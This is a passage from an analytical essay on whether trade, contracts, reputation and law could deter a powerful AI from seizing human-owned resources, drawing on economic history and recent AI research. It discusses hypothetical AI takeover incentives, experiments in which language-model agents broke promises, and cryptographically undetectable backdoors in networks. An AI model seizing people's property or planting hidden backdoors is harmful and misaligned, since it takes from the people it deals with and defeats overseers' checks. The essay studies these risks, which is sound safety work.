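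*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a response to his post, traces the problem to the theory's assumption that either side can refuse to trade and look after itself. In the economist David Ricardo's example of comparative advantage, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine, and either country is free to stop. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want the Portuguese to do whatever they were relatively best at, but they could no longer refuse a bad deal, and he might take both their land and their labour. Seizure therefore needn't end all the gains from working together. The loss is largest where people work badly under compulsion. A guard can easily see whether a prisoner is digging, but not whether an engineer is really trying to find a fault.

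Salib and Goldstein reply that trade becomes more valuable as an AI improves, because each hour of its chip time is worth more, so it gains more by leaving routine work to people. But a better AI can also do more with the land and energy that people use, so seizing those resources becomes more valuable too. The theory of comparative advantage doesn't determine which gain grows faster.

A better reply is that a powerful agent may need very little labour to pay for what it wants. Freedonia saves only the labour of baking 30 buns by stealing the hot dogs instead of buying them. If it learned to bake 100 times faster and the price stayed the same, those buns would take it about five minutes, and even a small risk of a fight would outweigh the saving. Similarly, an AI that could design vaccines with almost no effort might find it easier to buy a power station than to steal one. The argument is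 weaker for things that people won't sell at any price, such as the farmland they need for food. It also fails if they insist on payment in something the AI is short of.

As an example of a strong country that prefers to pay, Salib told Filan that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without facing any serious military obstacle, but buys Guatemalan coffee instead. However, in 1954 the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, which had expropriated land from the United Fruit Company, an American business. Historians disagree about whether the company's losses or fear of communism mattered more. Still, the United States did not annex Guatemala, and it kept buying the country's coffee.

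### The harvest that nobody plants

Seizure can also cause a loss of production, even if the attacker never wanted to trade. People who expect someone to take what they produce have little reason to build factories or to plant more than they can eat or hide.

Russia's Bolshevik government ran into this problem under War Communism, its economic policy from 1918 to 1921. It nationalised industry, banned most private trade and sent armed detachments to take whatever grain it thought peasants could spare. A peasant who grew an extra sack could expect to lose it. In *An Economic History of the USSR*, Alec Nove puts the grain harvest at about 80 million tons in 1913, 46 million in 1920 and 38 million in 1921. Large-scale industry produced about a fifth as much in 1921 as in 1913.

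Requisitioning can't explain all of this, because Russia was also fighting a civil war. Armies took men and horses from the farms, and the front lines cut factories off from coal and oil. Drought ruined the 1921 harvest, while the 1913 harvest had been unusually good. Peasants also hid grain from the officials who counted it, so the true fall was probably smaller than the recorded one. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011), Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison found that most of the fall in national income came after 1917. The First World War is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause, but this finding doesn't separate the effects of the civil war and confiscation.

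In March 1921, facing peasant revolts and a naval mutiny, Lenin replaced requisitioning with a tax that peasants knew in advance, and let them sell what was left. By 1925 the harvest was back to about 72 million tons. The recovery is hard to interpret, because most of the fighting had also stopped by then. The change of policy is stronger evidence than the harvest. The government had just defeated every army that opposed it, yet it stopped taking the whole surplus, partly because it needed peasants to keep planting.

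The Soviet state returned to seizure at the end of the 1920s, when it forced peasants into collective farms. According to Nove's figures, the harvest fell slightly between 1928 and 1931, from about 73 million tons to 70 million, but the state's share more than doubled, from about 11 million tons to 23 million. Millions then died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. Seizure reduced what the country produced but still gave the state more grain. Lost production deters a strong agent only to the extent that it reduces what the agent itself gets. An AI that could run a farm or a factory without the previous owner might lose nothing when that owner stopped working, and some owners produce nothing anyway.

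### Whether trade keeps the peace

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people, including a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But countries trade more with those they don't expect to fight, so some of the link may come from peace encouraging trade. Trade doesn't guarantee peace either, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

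An experiment can rule out that reverse effect. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for several weeks. *Valuing Peace* (2019) reports that these voters moved towards parties that favoured the peace process. Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects overall, so the shift may have come from owning shares, which could make people think about the economic cost of war, rather than from trading with an enemy. The experiment also measured only votes and attitudes, not violence.

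Jha's earlier study, *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), did look at violence, comparing South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports with towns that had not. Between 1850 and 1950, the former ports were about five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots, even though their populations were more mixed. The ports were not chosen at random, so other differences between the towns may explain part of the gap. Jha argues that Muslim merchants had connections across the Indian Ocean that Hindus could neither copy nor seize, so both groups gained from working together and developed institutions that supported it. Killing a merchant would have destroyed those connections, whereas a data centre may keep running after someone steals it.

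## Why a strong agent can gain from being bound

An AI can steal a chip plant only after somebody has built it. Suppose a builder could construct one for 60, and it would be worth 100 to the AI. They agree on a price of 80, payable when the plant is finished. If the AI is strong enough to take the plant and no court can make it pay, the builder expects to lose the 60 and never starts work. The AI then misses out on the 20 it would have gained by buying the plant. It would be better off if a court could force it to pay, even though it would lose the option to steal the plant.

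The economist Thomas Schelling explained the principle in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, and Schelling pointed out that this right gives the corporation the power to make a promise. Few people would lend to a company, or work for it before it paid them, if they had no way to collect what it owed.

One of Schelling's examples is a kidnapper who would like to let his captive go. The captive would promise not to talk to the police, but once free he will have reason to break that promise, so the kidnapper can't accept it. This is a commitment problem: a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Schelling suggests that the captive could confess to a crime of his own, which the kidnapper could reveal if the captive went to the police.

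An agent that nobody can hold to account often can't make promises that others will believe. It can still buy things for cash, but it can't easily borrow, hire people who are paid at the end of the month, or collect payment for work it hasn't done yet.

Being able to make binding promises also has a drawback, because other people can force an agent to make them. A secret ballot, for example, prevents voters from proving how they voted, which stops them from selling their votes but also protects them from threats. This drawback should matter less to a strong agent, which has less to fear from threats.

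### England's kings and their lenders

For much of the seventeenth century, nobody could hold the English Crown to the terms of its loans. According to *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), James I borrowed about £100,000 in London in 1617, for one year at 10% interest. After a year he paid the interest but not the principal, and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8% in 1624, and repaid the principal only in 1628. It had to threaten people to get loans like this one, and by the 1630s it couldn't borrow at all in London or abroad. Later kings found it easier to borrow, but in 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt.

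In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne, and Parliament gave it to William III and Mary II on new terms. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could check how the Crown spent its money, and the king could no longer dismiss judges whenever he liked. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside the revenue from particular taxes to pay the interest. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, handled the government's loans and couldn't lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. Since Parliament represented the wealthy, a default would need the consent of the people who stood to lose from it.

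English government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from less than 3% of national income to about 40%. William III used the money to fight a major war against France. The government paid 14% interest on its first long-term loan in 1693, between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that lenders trusted the government more because it could no longer change the rules on its own.

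Other economic historians dispute this explanation. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of war, and that they moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also paid no lower rates than European countries that protected property less well. The fall from 14% that North and Weingast report begins five years after the revolution, in the middle of a war, so their figures don't compare the new system with the old one.

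Interest rates in London had also been falling before 1688. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, used the accounts of the Corporation of London, the city's government, to show that rates fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century, in parallel with rates in Amsterdam. Lenders trusted the city more than the king, so the rates it paid are weak evidence about trust in the Crown. But their fall makes it harder to credit the revolution with cheap borrowing in general.

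Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, still thinks the revolution changed a great deal, but he emphasises a different limit. Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods, so the king regularly had to ask for more. Cox estimates that Parliament could threaten to cut off about 7% of the Crown's annual income under James II and 69% under William and Mary. Because Parliament could stop the money, it was willing to grant much more of it. Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

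Lenders may therefore have trusted the government both because it had more money to repay them and because it had less freedom to default. Both explanations depend on limits the Crown had accepted. So the growth in taxes and borrowing is fairly good evidence that a ruler can gain from being bound, while the fall in interest rates is weak evidence.

However, the Crown accepted these limits because it was forced to, not to get better credit. North and Weingast stress that its opponents often used violence, during a century in which one king was executed and another deposed. They think the opposition would probably have failed if the Crown had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. The limits also benefited a later king, not the ones who had fought them. A strong agent might likewise resist a limit that would benefit it in the long run, especially if it had to give up power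 now.

### Why a good reputation may not be enough

Even a patient ruler may need outside limits, although the prospect of borrowing again gives him a reason to repay his debts. North and Weingast point out that this reason fails when a ruler is fighting for survival and cares little about future loans. It can also fail when a new lender turns up. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

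Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff made a more general objection in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989). They showed that even a patient borrower will eventually do better by defaulting, as long as it can save and insure itself afterwards. The threat of never getting another loan is then too weak to make it repay.

Suppose a country earns 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones, and the two alternate. It borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 21 in the following good year, which leaves it with 100 to spend in bad years and 99 in good ones. One good year, it refuses to repay, and nobody ever lends to it again. In that year and every later good year, it instead deposits 19.05 in a foreign bank at 5% interest, then withdraws 20 in the next bad year. It still has 100 to spend in bad years, but now has 100.95 in good ones. Lenders can work this out in advance, so they never make the first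 loan.

Real economies don't alternate so neatly, and several bad years in a row could empty the account. Bulow and Rogoff therefore assume that the country can also buy insurance, paying in advance so that the insurer doesn't need to trust it. Their argument then covers any pattern of good and bad years. Lenders will only lend if they expect to get their money back with interest, so at some point the country must owe more than its future loans are worth to it. From then on, it can save and insure itself with the money it would have repaid, and have some left over.

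Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lenders need direct sanctions, such as the power to seize a borrower's property abroad or disrupt its trade. Lenders can safely lend only about as much as those sanctions would cost the borrower. Creditors used such sanctions against Argentina after it defaulted in 2001. No foreign court could seize property inside Argentina, but in 2012 an American hedge fund persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval ship. An international tribunal soon ordered its release. Rulings by US courts did more damage, because they stopped Argentina from paying its other bondholders until it also paid the funds that had sued. Argentina settled with the main funds in 2016.

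An agent that no court can reach could still borrow if lenders can take or cut off something it values. It might rely on imported chips that lenders could withhold, or leave valuable assets with someone else as security. Rulers once exchanged hostages for the same reason. But security is useless if the borrower is strong enough to take it back, so borrowing becomes harder for an agent as its power over everyone else grows.

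Bulow and Rogoff's result depends on banks and insurers keeping their promises to a borrower that has just broken its own. Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright showed in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (2000) that reputation can support lending if lenders can't bind themselves either, because a defaulter then has nowhere safe to put its savings. This describes an AI without legal standing fairly well, since any bank could refuse to return its deposit. But a strong AI might be able to store and guard its own wealth. In the example, a country that kept 20 in a vault each good year would have 100 to spend every year, which is still slightly better than borrowing.

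### Trade with people who could rob you

If a strong agent can't make a believable promise, the weaker side can sometimes arrange a deal that doesn't require one. The economist Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007) describes such a case in nineteenth-century West Central Africa. Armed caravans of middlemen travelled inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax, which they sold to Europeans on the coast. The caravans were often strong enough to plunder the villages that produced these goods, and no government would have stopped them.

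The villagers responded by keeping very little in stock, so a caravan that had made the long journey inland would find almost nothing to steal. It could go home with nothing or pay in advance for goods that the villagers would collect later. Once it had paid, it had good reason to leave them unharmed, because it would lose its money if they died or fled. It also had a reason to protect them from other raiders.

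The middlemen paid first, so the villagers didn't have to trust them to pay later. The middlemen needed less trust because they could come back with guns if the goods weren't ready. This threat enforced the agreement as a court would, but only against the weaker side. A powerful AI might trade with humans the same way, always paying in advance and collecting by force if necessary.

This method protects only things that don't exist yet or that nobody has gathered. A data centre already exists, and its owner can't hide it. Keeping stocks low also means producing and storing less than one could, as it did for the Russian peasants who grew only what they could eat or hide. Nor did it stop raiders from seizing the villagers themselves, and slave traders had been taking captives from the region for centuries. Leeson's historical sources can show that people traded on credit in this way, but not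 how much raiding it prevented.

### Giving the courts something to take

Today's AI agents can't resist a court by force, and courts can reach most of what they use. *Superintelligence and Law* describes a hypothetical start-up whose founder leaves most of the work to AI agents. One agent buys market data under a contract and could sue if the seller failed to deliver. Another licenses someone else's technology under a non-disclosure agreement and could sue if the owner leaked the start-up's commercial secrets. The other parties to these deals will also want somebody to sue if an agent breaks an agreement. For now they could sue the founder or the company, but that may do little to change the behaviour of an agent that neither can fully control.

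Suing the agent itself is difficult because it can be hard to work out which agent to sue. An AI can copy itself, pass parts of a job to other systems and then shut the copies down. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this to a pair of identical twins, one of whom gets the blame whenever either does something wrong. Punishing the blamed twin will never deter the other if she doesn't care about her sister.

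Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It would have its own legal standing. Every official action would carry a digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give its subordinates limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100. The law would treat any action carrying the certificate as the A-corp's, so a court wouldn't have to work out which copy of the AI had acted.

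If an A-corp caused harm, it would pay damages out of its own assets, including the computing power its AIs need to run. Arbel and colleagues argue that almost any goal requires resources, so the AIs in charge would try not to lose them, even if they cared nothing for the law. They would also avoid giving control to AIs with different goals, which might waste the money or get the A-corp sued. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of resources and disappear.

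The threat of liability is only as large as the A-corp's assets. Suppose an A-corp that owns $10 million considers a project that would earn it $12 million but has an even chance of causing $100 million of damage instead. Half the time it gains $12 million, and half the time it loses its $10 million, so on average it comes out $1 million ahead. If it owned enough to pay for all the damage, it would stand to lose $44 million on average and would turn the project down. The law could reduce this problem by requiring A-corps to hold more money or buy insurance.

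An AI stealing a data centre would also have no reason to identify itself with its certificate, so investigators would have to trace it some other way before they could confiscate anything. Even then, confiscation works only if the state can overcome any resistance from the AI. A-corps could therefore make an AI answerable while the state is stronger than it is, and might give it valuable credit and customers, but they couldn't restrain an AI that was able to defy the courts.

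### An experiment with contracts between AIs

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do better when they can bind themselves, using a simple board game. Two copies of the same language model each had to cross a 16-square board from one corner to the opposite one, giving up a chip of the right colour for each square they entered. One player started with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often needed each other's help. A player scored 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for every chip it had left, but nothing if it didn't get there.

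In the basic version, players could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep their promises. The six models failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for the most reliable model to 94% for the least. In other versions, the players could negotiate a contract before the game began. One type of contract listed the squares each player would pay for, and a program made the payments automatically.

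These automatic contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% of the maximum to 89%. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the far corner in 79% of games, up from 61%. With contracts in ordinary language, which another AI model interpreted at every turn, both reached it in only 46% of games. Players with these contracts seemed to rely on them too heavily and made too few of the extra trades they needed.

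On boards where only one player could finish alone, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This is partly because the scoring rules already let the stronger player get 70 points on its own, and an even swap of chips would leave it at 70. To gain anything, it had to receive more than it gave. The weaker player could have accepted such a deal and still gained, because it would score nothing without help, but in about half of these contracts each side covered the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to spot better deals.

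All six models date from 2025, and a more capable AI might bargain harder. Most of the models played each board only once under each set of rules. More importantly, no player could grab the other's chips or interfere with the program that enforced the contract. The experiment shows that binding agreements can create gains to share, but it can't show whether an agent able to break them would agree to be bound.

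### Doing without courts

The program in that experiment enforced contracts without a judge or police. If AIs can bind themselves by technical means, they might get the benefits of contract law without a legal system.

The simplest substitute is to divide a deal into small steps. Schelling imagines two people who will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to go first, but if they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever risks much. An AI could similarly rent computers by the hour. This works less well for a chip plant, which is useless until it is nearly finished.

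Suppose instead that the neighbours with the warehouses let programs decide whether to raid, and that each program can read the other's code first. If both neighbours choose the same program, one that raids only when the other program differs from it, neither raids and each earns 4. A neighbour who switched to any other program would be raided and earn at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that programs like this can make cooperation stable even in a game played only once.

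A program this strict would attack a willing partner whose code differed from its own by a single comma. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a more flexible program that cooperates whenever it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

Two AIs could also build a third system together, check its design and give it control of their weapons or computers. If it were stronger than either, it could punish whichever broke their agreement. AIs that could do this might have little use for contract law among themselves, and humans, who have no source code to show, might be unable to take part in such arrangements.

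However, today's AI systems are much harder to check than a short program. They are neural networks, made of billions of numbers called weights. Arbel and colleagues note that anyone with access can look at the weights, but nobody has much idea what they mean. Watching how an AI behaves isn't a reliable alternative, because two systems can act alike while pursuing different goals.

Somebody can also hide flaws in a network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can make it misbehave when it receives a secret signal. For some simple kinds of network, no practical test can find the flaw, even with full access to the weights. More capable AIs may become much better at reading networks, but they may also become better at hiding things in them.

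Each AI would also need to know that the code it had inspected was the code the other was running, and that the other had no spare copies or weapons elsewhere. Mistakes in these checks are more dangerous when the AIs build a joint enforcer, because an AI that hid a flaw in the enforcer could use it to take everything its partner had handed over. Two AIs could avoid much of this risk by using a program short enough to check line by line, like the one that moved the chips in the board game. But that program worked because it already controlled the chips, and no program can hand over a power station that a stronger agent is holding by force.

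## How other powerful agents enforce property

A frail pensioner can't fight off a burglar, but she usually keeps what she owns because a burglar has to worry about the neighbours and the police. This is third-party enforcement, the punishment of a rule-breaker by agents other than the victim. It might also protect the owner of a power station from an AI that the owner could never defeat.

### Hobbes and the Foole

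The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described one form of this protection in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines a "Foole" (fool) who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. The Foole finds this most convincing when the prize is so large, such as a kingdom, that the winner no longer needs to fear anyone.

Hobbes replies that nobody can survive by their own strength where no common power keeps the peace. Everyone needs allies, and allies want people who keep their word, especially once the other side has done its part. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can join or stay in an alliance only if its members misjudge him. They might, but he can't count on it, so Hobbes considers cheating a bad decision even when it turns out well.

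This reply works best against cheats whom others can identify. Hobbes writes as if a man who breaks an agreement also declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, but a careful cheat would keep quiet. Hobbes also believed that people are roughly equal in strength, so that even the strongest needs help. The Foole had asked about someone powerful enough to ignore everyone else, and Hobbes in effect answers that nobody can reasonably expect to become that powerful. That may have been true of seventeenth-century Englishmen. It would also be true of an AI that could beat any single rival but not several together, though not of one that could beat all its rivals at once.

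Matthew Barnett argues that an AI would have to be vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including other AIs, before it had a strong reason to attempt a takeover. A weaker AI that stole would face opposition from every other AI, company and government with a stake in secure property.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) expects many different AI systems to coexist. She argues that if the law protected their property and continued existence, they would join humans in stopping any system that tried to take over. They could also act as fast as that system, which human police could not. She gives reasons for this prediction but doesn't test it. Her argument is weaker if most of the systems are copies of a few models, because copies that share a goal may not care which of them controls the resources.

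### How many partners it takes

Suppose an AI can seize assets worth 100 to it, but each partner that then stops trading with it loses it 1 in every later period. If the AI's discount factor δ is 0.95, the total loss per partner is 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 0.95/(1 − 0.95), which is 19. The AI is still better off seizing the assets if five partners leave, because it loses 95, but not if six leave, because it loses 114.

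The number of partners needed changes quickly with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Loss from each partner | Partners needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.95, permanent boycott | 19 | 6 |
| δ = 0.99, permanent boycott | 99 | 2 |
| δ = 0.9, permanent boycott | 9 | 12 |
| δ = 0.95, boycott ends after ten periods | 7.6 | 14 |
| δ = 0.95, permanent boycott, but only a 50% chance that anyone traces the theft | 9.5 | 11 |

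A boycott also hurts the partners who join it. If each earns 1 a period from trading with the AI, each also loses 19 by leaving. When there are exactly six partners, each can see that the threat fails unless it takes part. When there are 20, each may hope that enough others will leave, and if most do, too few will. A boycott also can't undo a theft that has already happened, which gives the remaining partners another reason to keep trading.

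One solution is to punish anyone who keeps dealing with the thief. Suppose the six partners also trade with each other on the same terms, and one of them expects the other five to boycott both the thief and anyone who stays with it. If that partner stays with the thief, it keeps one relationship worth 19 and loses five worth 95 in total. The thief would have to give it at least 76 to make up the difference, but with the other five partners gone, the thief has only 5 left to share.

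But if the same partner expects the other five to stay, it would lose 19 by leaving and achieve nothing. The thief then doesn't need to share anything. Six partners with identical interests could either stop a thief or keep trading with it, depending on what they expect of each other.

### Whether people and AI agents pay to punish

People often punish cheats even when they gain nothing by it. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter asked groups of four to contribute money to a shared project. Participants could then pay to reduce the earnings of anyone who had contributed too little. Many did so, although the groups changed every round and no one met the same person twice. People contributed much more when punishment was possible.

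AI agents vary more. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had copies of a language model play a game in which recipients got twice what the giver gave up. When agents could also spend resources to punish each other, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up better off, but groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, let agents choose between a group whose members could spend resources to reward or punish each other and a group without that option. Some ordinary language models kept cooperating at high levels. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, did much worse and often left others to contribute.

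AI developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiments also provide little evidence about dominant agents, because every player had the same powers. Nobody could take another's resources by force, punishment always worked, and the rules fixed how much the punisher gave up. If a dominant AI could retaliate against a boycott, the agents taking part might lose far more than trade.

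### How merchants restrained rulers

Medieval rulers could rob foreign merchants much as a powerful AI might rob people. A merchant in a foreign port had little protection beyond the ruler's promise. If the ruler broke it, the merchant could stay away, and the ruler would lose the merchant's taxes. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that merchants needed formal organisations called guilds to make rulers keep such promises. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later version of the argument, explains why a single merchant's threat stops working as trade grows.

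Suppose 1,000 merchants visit a city each year and bring trade worth a million silver coins in total. The city collects 10% in tax and spends 5% on protecting them. It makes 50 coins a year from the average merchant, and would save 50 by leaving one unprotected. But the city already has as many merchants as it can use, so if one left, the others would take over nearly all his business. Total trade might fall by only one coin, which would cost the city 0.05 coins a year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, all its future losses are worth less than one coin today, so the city gains by cheating him.

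Word of mouth alone wouldn't deter the city from cheating a merchant to save 50 coins. If five merchants heard the news and stayed away, trade might fall by 25 coins, and the city would lose only about 24 in total. If all the merchants stayed away, it would lose 50,000 a year, or 950,000 in total. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking such an embargo would mean an expected loss of 950. A guild could deter the city by spreading the news and telling everyone when to stop trading.

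An embargo also gives merchants a reason to break it, because a city with little trade left values each remaining merchant more and can credibly promise to treat him well. Greif and his co-authors therefore think that guilds needed power over their own members, and the history of the German merchants in Bruges supports this view.

In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign merchants left Bruges for Aardenburg because of mistreatment, and returned two years later under a new agreement. The city's leaders then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but kept mistreating the Germans, whose local organisation had no authority over merchants back home. In 1284 a group of German towns cut off food exports to Norway after Norwegians pillaged a German ship. When Bremen's merchants refused to take part, the other towns shut them out of every German trading station abroad.

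By 1307 the Germans could organise an embargo of Bruges by themselves, and this time the city kept to the resulting agreement. When they imposed another in 1358, any town that broke it faced permanent expulsion from the Hansa, the league of German trading towns. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break the embargo, but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

Other economists read this history differently. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but did not need to punish members for breaking embargoes. Many economic historians also see guilds largely as a way for merchants to win privileges and keep prices up. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* answers that powerful rulers would hardly have helped foreigners form a cartel against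 them. But a ruler might have welcomed a cartel that gave him a share of its profits. The German embargoes are good evidence that collective punishment sometimes worked, but weaker evidence that it was the main reason guilds existed.

An AI that traded with millions of people could rob one of them and lose little business, just as Bruges could rob a single merchant. Its other partners could deter it only if they acted together and it still needed what they sold. The embargo of Norway worked because the Norwegians depended on imported grain and soon faced famine. An AI with its own power stations and chip factories might not depend on its trading partners in this way.

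### A ruler who robs one group and pays another

A ruler can also try to stop his subjects from acting together by robbing some of them and sharing the proceeds with the rest. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose different interests make agreement difficult.

A simple version has a ruler and two groups, A and B, that each own 8 units. The ruler tries to take 3 from A. Either group can resist, which lowers its payoff by 1, but the ruler backs down only if both resist. The table gives A's payoff first.

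| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 7, 7 | 4, 8 |
| A gives in | 5, 7 | 5, 8 |

B does better by giving in, whatever A does. A foresees this and gives in too, so the ruler gets his 3, even though the two groups together could have stopped him for 2.

B has more reason to help if the game repeats and the ruler might rob it next. Suppose that if B abandons A now, A will never help B, and the ruler will take 3 from B in each later year. By resisting, B loses 1 this year but keeps that 3 in each later year, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.25. If the ruler expects both groups to resist, he won't try to rob either, and neither loses anything.

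But the ruler can offer B a share of what he takes from A. If he takes 3 from A every year and gives 2 of it to B, B ends up with 10 a year, compared with 8 if nobody robs anyone. However patient B is, it will side with the ruler as long as it believes the payments will continue. Repetition can therefore support an alliance against the victim just as well as one against the ruler.

Weingast applies his theory to the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II and, at first, James II had weakened the Whigs with the support of their rivals, the Tories. James then turned on the Tories too, and leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. The 1689 Bill of Rights listed things that no monarch could lawfully do, such as raise taxes without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories still disagreed about much, but both could now recognise the same violations.

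### What law adds to a balance of power

Even agents who all want to punish theft may fail to do so if they disagree about what counts as theft. Suppose an AI rents a data centre, the owner switches off half the machines in a dispute over the bill, and the AI takes over the building. The AI says it is enforcing its lease, and the owner calls it theft. If the AI has ten trading partners, each equally likely to agree with either side, it can expect five to leave. Using the figures from the earlier example, it would lose 95, so it still gains by seizing a building worth 100. If all ten know in advance that tenants are never allowed to take over a building by force, and each knows that the others know it, the AI can expect to lose up to 190.

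Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, in *What Is Law?* (2012), base a theory of law on this need for a common judgement. In their model, a seller who cheats suffers only if two buyers both boycott him, but each buyer has her own idea of what counts as cheating. A public institution that classifies conduct as right or wrong lets them act together, even if it has no police. Its rulings serve as a focal point, a solution to a coordination problem that each person expects the others to choose. Each buyer will join the boycotts only if the rulings match her own views often enough to make joining worthwhile, so an institution that always favoured one buyer would lose the other's support.

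Medieval Iceland, which had no king, army or police, came close to having law without a state. From about 930, an official called the lawspeaker recited a third of the law each year at a national assembly, where courts also heard disputes. If a court declared a man a full outlaw, anyone could kill him, and anyone who fed or sheltered him committed an offence. His enemies had to carry out the sentence, but everyone else knew from the ruling not to help him.

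Law can also coordinate the people who would have to carry out a seizure. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) study administrators whom a government asks to violate human rights. They argue that laws can change what administrators expect of each other if everyone knows the laws and knows that everyone else does. An official who would lose his job by refusing alone may refuse if he thinks his colleagues will too. An AI that could seize a power station with its own robots and copies of itself would not need such people, as a human ruler always does.

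### Whether law makes any difference

If people can enforce property rights themselves, they may not need formal law. Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) describes something like this in rural Shasta County, California. When cattle strayed and damaged a neighbour's land, the law on who should pay depended on how the county had classified the area. Residents mostly ignored the law and often misunderstood it. They expected the animals' owner to put things right. If he didn't, they gossiped about him, and in extreme cases they might injure or kill his cattle.

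Salib and Goldstein accept that norms work well in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. They think formal law becomes vital when strangers do complicated business at a distance, and they expect an economy full of advanced AIs to work this way. Gossip would also be less effective against an AI that can copy itself, since others may not know which copy cheated them.

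Realist scholars of international relations make another version of the charge, arguing that states follow international law only when it suits them because no higher authority enforces it. Salib and Goldstein answer that judges, police and AI companies live under a working legal system. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract while the law treats the AI as property, even if she can see that enforcing it would make conflict less likely. Companies are also unlikely to give their obsolete models bank accounts unless the law requires it. These are good reasons to think that law affects how people treat AIs, but weaker reasons to think it would restrain an AI that could resist the police.

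Salib and Goldstein then suppose that the realists are right and law can't change what anyone gains from trade or attack. Their combined game still has two equilibria, mutual trade and mutual attack. Giving AIs rights could help both sides settle on trade, because it would signal that humans value long-term cooperation and intend to pursue it.

How much each side needs such a signal depends on what trade is worth. The table shows how sure a side must be that the other will trade before trading becomes the better choice. It uses the game's payoffs of 5,000 for a one-sided attack, nothing for the victim and 1,000 each for a mutual attack.

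| Total value of peaceful trade to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

When trade first becomes worth more than attack, after 1,667 rounds, each side would therefore still need to be almost certain that the other would not attack. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more in the long run, in which case a little trust would be enough. They think legal rights would help most when the payoffs are closer together, or when either side doubts that the other understands the payoffs or will act rationally.

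A signal is useful only if the other side believes it. Humans who planned to attack an AI later might also grant it rights now, to keep it quiet while they prepared. Salib and Goldstein hope that a long series of ordinary contracts would build trust that a statute alone could not. Each honoured contract would be some evidence of good faith, but a side waiting for a better moment to attack would honour its contracts too.

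They also concede that neither side can credibly promise not to shut down the courts, so the courts depend on other agents who are willing and able to defend them. If an AI shut down one country's courts, other governments and AIs might still punish it, unless it could defeat them all.

By the early thirteenth century, a handful of families had taken over most of Iceland's chieftaincies. The courts still existed, but ordinary farmers had little hope of enforcing a judgment against these families because few independent chieftains were left to support them. The families fought each other for decades, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king.

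## The fear of being the next target

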